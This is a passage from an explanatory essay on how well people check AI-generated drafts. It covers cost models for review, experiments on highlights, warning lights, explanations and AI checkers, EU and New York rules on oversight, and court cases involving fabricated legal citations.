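Lijo's main example is a one-page financial brief with nine figures. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. An escaped error costs 600 minutes of work later. If a share p of drafts is faulty and a full check finds every error, checking pays when

p × 600 > 27, or p > 27/600 = 4.5%.

If 10% of drafts are faulty, a full check saves an average of 33 minutes per draft. At 5% it saves only 3 minutes, and at 2% it loses 15. Checking therefore saves less time as models improve, even though they still make errors. At 2%, 20 of every 1,000 drafts are faulty, and an organization choosing between a full check and none would save time by letting all 20 through.

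The share of drafts that must be faulty before checking is worthwhile depends on how large a loss an error causes and who bears it. If a missed error would waste 6,000 minutes, a 27-minute check that catches every error saves time on average when more than 0.45% of drafts are faulty. But a reviewer who would personally lose only an hour has no selfish reason to check unless more than 45% are faulty, even if a client or patient would lose far more. Reviewers also miss errors, which raises the threshold. If a missed error would waste 600 minutes and the reviewer catches 30% of errors, the same check saves time only when more than 15% of drafts are faulty.

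Reviewers can also check part of a draft. In Lijo's more general model, a reviewer who searches a faulty draft for V minutes finds the error with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute is worth less than the one before. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 600. Checking then pays only if more than 5/(600 − 10) ≈ 0.85% of drafts are faulty, and the best checking time above that threshold is 5 × ln(p/0.85%) minutes.

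| Faulty drafts | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

As the share of faulty drafts falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves more than 11 minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape. This exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that each draft has at most one error and that the reviewer raises no false alarms and knows the true error rate.

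An organization has to estimate what share of its drafts contain errors. To be 95% confident that the share is below 4.5%, it has to check about 67 drafts and find no errors, so even an organization that could safely skip review has to do a fair amount of it first.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of this model on AI reviewers rather than people. A version of Claude checked briefs on three companies' quarterly results, and some of the briefs contained a planted wrong figure. Claude could look up one figure at a time, and its instructions included the 3-minute and 600-minute times.

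When the instructions gave the true error rate, the AI reviewer nearly always checked either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up no figures in about three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it looked up all nine in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it always did. This was not ideal, because even a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in a separate test.

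The reviewer did much worse when Lijo's instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Based on the stated times for checking and later work, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a figure that exposed one, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a figure. An added instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

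An AI model that follows the costs in its instructions is weak evidence about a busy doctor. The theory does, however, make four predictions that researchers could test on people:

- Checking time falls by the same amount each time the error rate drops tenfold.
- If reviewers know the true error rate and it stays above the threshold, a better model doesn't reduce the share of drafts with escaped errors.
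- Making output easier to check reduces both escaped errors and total time.
- Reviewers who trust a model too much work faster and let more errors through.

The experiment tested only the first and last of these, and only on one AI model.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of management consultants fits the last prediction. The researchers chose a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. According to Lijo, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right only 60.0% of the time. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but they may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences.

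### Rare errors and long sessions

In Lijo's model, the catch rate falls because reviewers choose to spend less time on better drafts. Research on visual search suggests that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when their task is to find every one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They tended to give up sooner when tools were rare.

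People also detect less the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

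No published experiment seems to test either effect on people reviewing generated text. The rare-target effect seems more likely to carry over, because a reviewer of drafts that are nearly always correct also has to decide when to stop looking. If it does, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in the experiments on patient messages and programming, where errors were common.

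Mackworth's result is harder to apply to doctors reviewing AI drafts. His subjects watched for a double step of a clock hand, which was over in a moment, whereas a wrong dose stays on the page. Doctors also often read drafts in short bursts between patients. The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long watch, may matter more to someone who spends hours watching an AI system work.

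### How thoroughly people check at work

Most empirical research on human oversight uses controlled, largely artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Evidence about ordinary work comes mainly from people's own reports.

In August 2025, Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in the UK for *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026). Of these, 141 used AI scribes. Among the users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. About 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Most considered the errors minor or moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical.

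Like other edit rates, these figures leave out errors the GPs missed. Many of the corrections were probably stylistic, since more GPs reported correcting nearly every note than the reported error rates would explain.

About two-thirds of the users saw more than 25 patients a day. At two minutes per note, checking 26 notes would take 52 minutes. Even so, 80% of users said the scribe reduced their documentation time, and 70% said it reduced their mental workload. These GPs had chosen to adopt scribes early, so they may be more enthusiastic than most. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. When the research organization METR timed experienced software developers in early 2025, they took about 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

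Some software practitioners describe the opposite experience from the GPs. One interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt obliged to read AI output line by line because they were accountable for it, and said AI had not eased their mental load. The GPs had just heard the conversations their notes described, whereas a programmer may have to work out from scratch what unfamiliar code does.

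*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that, across occupations, 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This figure includes anyone who did so even once, perhaps for something trivial, and doesn't measure how often. Checking also seems to depend on confidence. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* found that people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

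### More to review and less skill to review it

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, give people more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make review harder while weakening the abilities it requires. A person overseeing an agent may have to follow its plans, tool choices and actions as well as its final output, and agents produce all this faster than anyone can read it. People who are repeatedly asked for approval can stop paying attention to what they approve.

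Some simple arithmetic illustrates the problem. If an agent takes 40 steps and has an independent 1% chance of an error at each, it will make at least one error in

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

of its tasks. At 3 minutes per step, checking one task takes two hours. If each error costs 600 minutes, this is time well spent, because the agent makes an average of 0.4 errors per task, at an expected cost of 240 minutes. But three agents that each finish a task every hour would create six hours of checking per hour. A reviewer could not keep up, even though each check was worthwhile. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and notes that it can begin long before anyone sees a failure.

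The argument about skill goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". As machines take over routine work, people get less practice, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens. A lawyer who no longer drafts contracts may become worse at noticing a missing clause, and beginners may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues add that hasty approvals could make the AI worse if developers use them in training.

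Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorize as it works. They agree that better tools would help, but argue that tools alone cannot prevent fatigue or make up for missing expertise. They also say that no AI system is yet aligned well enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that current safety rules still require it.

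The growing volume of material is easier to establish than the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports, research on earlier automation and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. Reduced connectivity during assisted writing does not show that these people later became worse at finding errors. A stronger study would test reviewers on deliberately planted errors before and after months of AI use, and compare them with a similar group that kept working without it.

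Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its output faster. An organization that tracked only review speed could mistake the change for an improvement.

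## Ways to help reviewers that have been tested

An organization that cannot give its reviewers more time can try to help them use the time they have more effectively. Researchers have tested procedures that make reviewers think before accepting an answer, highlights on doubtful passages, warnings about the output as a whole, sources and explanations, and checks by a second AI model.

### Thinking before accepting

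Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's. Reviewers who have already examined the evidence should find it easier to notice when the AI's answer doesn't fit it.

Schlicker and colleagues tested this in their heart-sound experiment, in which 30 practicing physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified recordings as normal or abnormal with help from a non-generative AI. Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording themselves, then saw the AI's classification and could change their own.

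The researchers told everyone that the system was 96% accurate in validation, but they made it get worse during the test. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help participants. On the last ten sounds, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for this gap, so the result is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

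There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong by then, so participants who were right 52% of the time must have given the AI's answer the other 48%. Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so some participants had evidently reached the right answer and then switched to the AI's. Their confidence in their own answers started to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

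Earlier results were more favorable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 199-person experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which cognitive forcing reduced, but did not eliminate, overreliance on AI recommendations. Explaining the recommendations did not reduce overreliance.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment with generated text, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. The AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it for each task. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants judged whether the output was ready to use, answered a question designed to make them think, and then judged it again.

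One group had to say what the AI must have assumed when it chose a particular step. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load, although participants considered the question about the most important step more helpful. Asking both questions did not help further and may have been worse than asking one.

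In the two newer experiments, the participants who classified heart sounds had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, while the writers had to question output they had already seen. Committing first can also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had.

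The main drawbacks of cognitive forcing are that it takes time and tries reviewers' patience. Ghosh and colleagues note that people in the 2021 experiment tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required box. It also warns against adding such a step while keeping a deadline that leaves no time for it.

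Recording an answer takes one click when the choice is between normal and abnormal. For a discharge letter, it would mean writing the letter, which defeats the purpose of having a draft. Before opening the draft, a doctor could instead note a few things the letter must contain, such as the current dose and the date of the next appointment. The doctor could also use these notes to check the draft for omissions, but neither of the newer experiments tested this approach.

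### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting directs a reviewer's time to the passages most likely to be wrong. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a test of highlighting that MIT and the consulting firm Accenture ran with Accenture's business research staff. Participants had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts used to generate it, and could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source.

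One group saw plain text. A second group saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of items from the prompt that were missing from the output. A third group saw these markings too, along with purple marking text as probably correct because it matched the prompt and other sources.

| Highlighting | Omissions found | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Baseline |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
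| Likely errors, omissions and correct text | 48% | 43% longer for one summary, 61% longer for the other |

Participants without highlights also missed more errors, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These percentages are relative, so if people with highlights had missed 40% of the errors in each summary, for example, those without would have missed about 52% in the first and 44% in the second.

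Marking the text that was probably correct added a lot of time with no apparent benefit. Highlighting only the likely problems added less time, but participants still found only about half the omissions. This may be partly because some planted errors had no highlight by design, but participants may also have seen items on the list and ignored them. Their final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text.

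The highlights in this experiment were better than an automatic tool might produce, because people helped make them. Participants also did not seem to notice the benefit. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Renée Gosline of MIT as saying that those with highlights were no more likely to report that the highlights had made them more accurate.

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) used fully automatic highlights. GPT-5 checked each sentence of AI-written answers about fictional companies against source documents. Twelve people in Japan read the answers, some with planted hallucinations, and took a short quiz on the facts. They could open the source documents but had only five minutes per answer.

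Participants answered 78.1% of the quiz questions correctly without highlights and 84.4% when suspect sentences were highlighted in a single color. They scored 87.5% when sentences that contradicted the source and sentences it did not support had separate colors, and 86.9% when each of these highlights also had a written explanation. Only the improvement from no highlights to one color was clear. The differences between the three highlighted versions could be due to chance, although participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful.

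These results probably show highlighting at its best. GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences with planted hallucinations and only 19 of the 501 correct ones. A detector is unlikely to do as well on messy clinical notes. The quiz measured whether participants learned the right facts, which is not quite the same as whether they caught errors.

A weaker detector leaves more errors unmarked, and readers may assume that unmarked text has been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding uncertain parts of a model's answer, warns of this risk. Some methods have a model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. These methods don't highlight a false claim if the model repeats it every time.

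Highlights can also point to supporting evidence. In *HoT* (2025), a model marked the facts in a question that its answer relied on, and people then spent nearly 25% less time checking its answers to arithmetic and reading problems. People who check faster may not check more accurately, though, and *HoT* cites earlier research in which poor highlights reduced accuracy.

### Warning signals

A warning signal rates the output as a whole, so the reviewer can decide how closely to check it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a traffic-light signal on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

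According to DecenTrialz's copy of the trial registration for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the control group saw only the recommendations. The other group first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, then saw each recommendation with a numerical accuracy rating and a colored light, with red for low confidence. The rating and the light came from the average of three language models from different families.

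Physicians with the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point drop caused by flawed advice in the team's first trial, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison is loose. The interval includes both a trivial benefit and a large one.

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so the light may not have caused all of the benefit. An accuracy figure could even do harm in other settings. Participants in the heart-sound experiment also saw one, and it may have led them to trust a failing system.

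The 7.6 points are an average over cases with and without errors, so they do not show what happened when the light was wrong. Averaging three models' ratings protects against a mistake by one model but not against a mistake they share. Suppose each model rates a faulty recommendation 20 out of 100 if it notices the error and 90 if it doesn't. The average is 43 if two models notice and 67 if only one does. If none does, the average is 90, which would probably produce a green light. Planted errors may be easier for other models to notice than ChatGPT's own errors, since models that learn from similar text can make similar mistakes.

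The harm from a wrong light depends on how reviewers respond to it. If s is the share of faulty drafts that get a red light, then

catch rate = s × (catch rate under red) + (1 − s) × (catch rate under green).

Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors without a light, 60% when the light is red and 10% when it is green. The light then raises the overall catch rate only if it marks more than 40% of faulty drafts red. If it marks 80% red, the catch rate rises to 50%, but reviewers miss 90% of the errors in drafts marked green, compared with 70% without the light. An organization could measure these effects with seeded errors, as long as the light marks some of them green.

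Reviewers might stop taking the red light seriously if it is often wrong. If 5% of drafts are faulty, and the light is red for 80% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the correct ones, about 70% of the red lights will be false.

Kamei and colleagues tested the effect of wrong signals directly in a follow-up of 240 trials. When they reversed the labels behind their highlights, participants scored lower on the quiz. The researchers call this result preliminary.

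The traffic light also requires three more models to assess every recommendation. Running them may cost little compared with a physician's time, but an organization would have to retest the light whenever one of the models changed.

### Sources and explanations

Reviewers can also receive material to help them judge the output, such as the source, a few relevant passages from it, or an explanation of why the AI's answer is right. An explanation is the quickest to read, but it can repeat the original error or give reasons to believe it.

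Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared all three with 162 members of the US public. Participants judged 15 AI-written answers about three articles on protecting threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators elsewhere cut their raids on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false answer gave the result as a 70% drop in predator sightings.

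One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a language model. The researchers told participants that this model was a different AI that would check the answer.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this concealed a large difference in what they got wrong. With 30% of answers wrong, a catch rate of d and a false alarm rate of f,

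share accepted = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − d)

share judged correctly = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3d.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives d, which we can then use to find f. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they come from this calculation.

| Material | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Judged correctly | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
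| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

People who read the AI explanation were the fastest and missed about 60% of the wrong answers, but they were just as confident as the other groups. They didn't trust the explanations more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did.

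The way Irons and colleagues produced the explanations probably made this result worse. They told a small language model to justify every answer, including wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model with neutral instructions might have misled people less. But commercial tools can generate explanations in much the same way, and a reader can't easily tell whether an explanation is an independent check or a defense of the answer.

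The passages cut review time by more than a quarter without lowering the catch rate, but they seem to have made people reject more correct answers, which would matter more where errors are rarer. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, accuracy was highest with the full text, though the difference from the passages was not statistically significant. Searching for paragraphs that match an answer is also poorly suited to catching omissions, because the answer doesn't contain the words needed to find the missing fact.

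Explanations worked better in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI help. The others saw a brief answer from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They used this output to reach a diagnosis rather than to check a finished document. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

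However, the step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably help radiologists reject wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief answer. With the list, they followed GPT-4's first choice 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. Each of these percentages comes from only a few cases.

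Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered briefly. Even after the researchers adjusted for this difference, radiologists did better when they saw its reasoning. But GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so their review did not improve its answers overall.

The radiologists could check each step against the scan and their own training, while Irons and colleagues' participants had only the explanation. This may be why explanations did so much more harm in that experiment. If so, reviewers who get an explanation should also get the source.

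Web search is another way to give reviewers evidence. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 560 people. One group saw fixed search results beside each AI answer, another could run their own searches, and a control group had neither. Both search groups rated hallucinations as less accurate than the control group did. People who ran their own searches also rated true answers as more accurate, so searching helped them tell true answers from hallucinations.

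The test conditions were favorable because the search results contained a correct answer about 91% of the time. Reviewers cannot use a web search to check what a patient said in a consultation. Searching also takes effort, and participants in both search groups had a lower opinion of the AI afterward. This lower opinion is a problem for a company selling the system but may be useful to an organization whose reviewers trust the AI too much.

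### A second model as checker

A second AI model can read every line without tiring and costs very little to run. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured what such checkers find by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors were altered statements, and others were deletions, such as removing a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Litvak then ran the papers through 11 configurations of several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools.

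The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover more errors, so the gain came from using different models. But the systems often missed the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of errors missed by all of them, found by multiplying their miss rates, would be about 0.02 instead of seven.

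All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Another language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions, so the counts are approximate. The models tested date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

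Checking a paper with GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents, or 4 cents for each planted error it caught, while one of the commercial tools cost about $50 per paper. The time it takes to read the comments is a bigger drawback than the price. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. All the systems together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were false alarms, and some probably pointed to real flaws in the original papers.

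To study why AI checkers miss omissions, Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error and had AI models judge each note against the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often the faulty note got the lower score, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the checker, this rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

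Rewording the instructions, combining several votes, and optimizing the prompt with software did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues argue that asking whether anything is missing gives the model nothing to examine.

They solved this by breaking the search for omissions into smaller questions. The checker lists the facts in the transcript, such as a penicillin allergy, then looks for each one in the note. One version does this in separate steps and shows the reviewer which fact is missing and how serious the omission is. The other version, whose flag rates changed so much on commercial scribes' notes, uses a single long prompt.

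| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged | Share of flags that are right if 10% of notes have an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 40% |

When each consultation produces one note, the single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note as the version with separate steps. The version with separate steps may save the reviewer more time, because it identifies the missing fact. A physician on the research team reviewed ten notes where that version and the best ordinary checker disagreed, and agreed with that version on all ten. Both versions still miss most omissions, especially when a fact missing from one part of the note appears in another.

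Neither Litvak nor Fox and colleagues tested whether people do better with these checkers' help. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on highlights, traffic lights and explanations, which all showed people another AI's assessment. Kamei and colleagues' participants did better when GPT-5 marked suspect sentences, and Qazi and colleagues' physicians did better with ratings from three models. In both experiments, the assisting AI looked for signs that the output was wrong. Irons and colleagues' participants caught fewer errors when a second AI, instructed to defend the answers, explained them.

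Even a useful checker could lower the catch rate if people relied on it too heavily. Suppose a doctor who reads notes alone catches 30% of omissions and then gets the checker that flags 24.6% of them. If the doctor keeps reading as carefully as before, acts on every correct flag, and the two miss omissions independently, together they will catch

1 − (0.70 × 0.754) ≈ 47%.

If the doctor stops looking for omissions and acts only on the flags, the catch rate will fall to 24.6%, lower than without the checker.

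## What the law asks of a reviewer, and what court filings show

Even with aids like these, organizations usually leave the final check to a person and treat that check as the reason the output is safe to use. The argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can see what they need to judge the output.
2. The reviewer has the power to change or reject it.
3. The reviewer has the time and attention to check it.
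4. The reviewer means to do the job properly.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines four similar conditions and calls a person's oversight effective only if it meets all four. It assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Example for a lawyer checking a brief |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Can read the cited cases and knows the area of law |
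| Causal power | The ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects | Can correct the brief or refuse to file it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | Is alert enough to keep checking to the last citation |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with due weight for other interests | Wants the brief to be accurate as well as persuasive |

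Someone who knows about an error, can remove it, and wants to remove it will normally do so. The argument is therefore sound if all its premises are true at once. If each of the four conditions held in 90% of reviews, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66% (0.9⁴).

### The four conditions applied to a brief

How a lawyer can detect an error depends on the kind of error. They can check that a cited case exists by looking it up in a legal database, but they have to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. If the brief leaves out an important case, there is no citation to look up. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal such an omission even in principle, because the lawyer would have to redo the research. This is a little too strong, since an experienced lawyer may remember the missing case, much as some physicians supplied missing advice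 in Biro and colleagues' experiment.

Causal power is usually less of a problem. The lawyer who signs a brief can correct it or refuse to file it. But a trainee may have only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that appears to matter but doesn't. An example is reporting doubts to a partner who has already decided to file.

A lawyer who has everything else needed for a full check may still lack the time. Suppose a brief has 40 citations. Confirming that the cases exist takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. Reading enough of each case to confirm that it supports the argument takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. A lawyer with three hours before the deadline can do the first check but not the second.

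Lawyers' intentions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring and also invite the best candidates. A lawyer similarly owes the court an accurate brief but wants to win for the client, and slightly overstating a helpful case might serve the client.

However, a lawyer can usually meet all four conditions with little effort when checking for an invented case. If invented cases still escape review and end up in court filings, that weakens the argument that review makes output safe. There is also less reason to assume that review will catch errors that take hours to check.

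### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as the circumstances require, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and stop the system. They must also be able to guard against automation bias by remaining "aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

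Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in these provisions. The Act has no direct equivalent of the fourth, fitting intentions, although its penalties give people a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. A reviewer checking a generated summary needs the source document, which is part of the input.

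An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot would not normally be using a high-risk system.

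American lawyers have more specific guidance in the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, which applies the association's model conduct rules to generative AI. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that, under the opinion, lawyers should never rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". They need a reasonable understanding of the technology but can draw on other people's expertise. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

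New York's Part 161 took effect on June 1, 2026. It covers civil and criminal cases in every court in the state system (New York Unified Court System, *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026). Lawyers may use AI and don't have to disclose it (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System*, 2026).

Part 161 includes a model rule that, according to Williams, applies where a judge adopts it. Pospis Law's *New York Courts' New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) reproduces the main passage, which requires anyone who prepares a court paper with AI to "carefully review" it and check for themselves that nothing in it, including cases and statutes, is "fabricated or fictitious". Their signature certifies that they have done this review. Under older rules, a signature already certifies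 that the paper contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument.

Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking required depends on the risk, while the New York model rule in effect requires a 100% catch rate for fabricated material. Neither sets a catch rate for other errors, such as a missing case, nor does Article 14.

### Two failures of review

*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-known early case of invented citations. The French researcher Damien Charlotin summarizes it in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. Lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them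 and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because of their "acts of conscious avoidance". Their limited subscription may help explain the original error, but not why they defended the cases after others had challenged them.

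On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated errors, despite having a written policy, compulsory training and a separate process for reviewing citations. It filed the motion in a New York bankruptcy court, where it represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026), learned of them a week after the filing and apologized to the judge by letter two days later (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026).

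The letter lists corrections to 21 paragraphs in the motion. One citation had the wrong volume, page and year. The motion also quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side. The correction removes this claim, which anyone could have checked by reading the section.

According to Dietderich, lawyers at the firm must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI. They are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the firm's manual requires them to check every citation independently. He wrote that the AI policy was not followed when the motion was prepared, and that the firm's ordinary citation review also missed the errors. He attributed some of the errors at least partly to people, but did not say which errors.

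The firm rechecked its other filings in the case and corrected another 21 paragraphs in five documents. Most of these errors were minor, such as wrong paragraph numbers, and the firm did not believe AI had caused any of them. Its review had therefore missed human errors as well.

The firm's lawyers had the power to correct the errors and could have found them, since another firm did. That leaves time, attention and intention as possible explanations. The lawyers may have been short of time because it was an emergency motion, but Dietderich did not say who checked it or how long they had.

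### Errors that remain after the fake cases are gone

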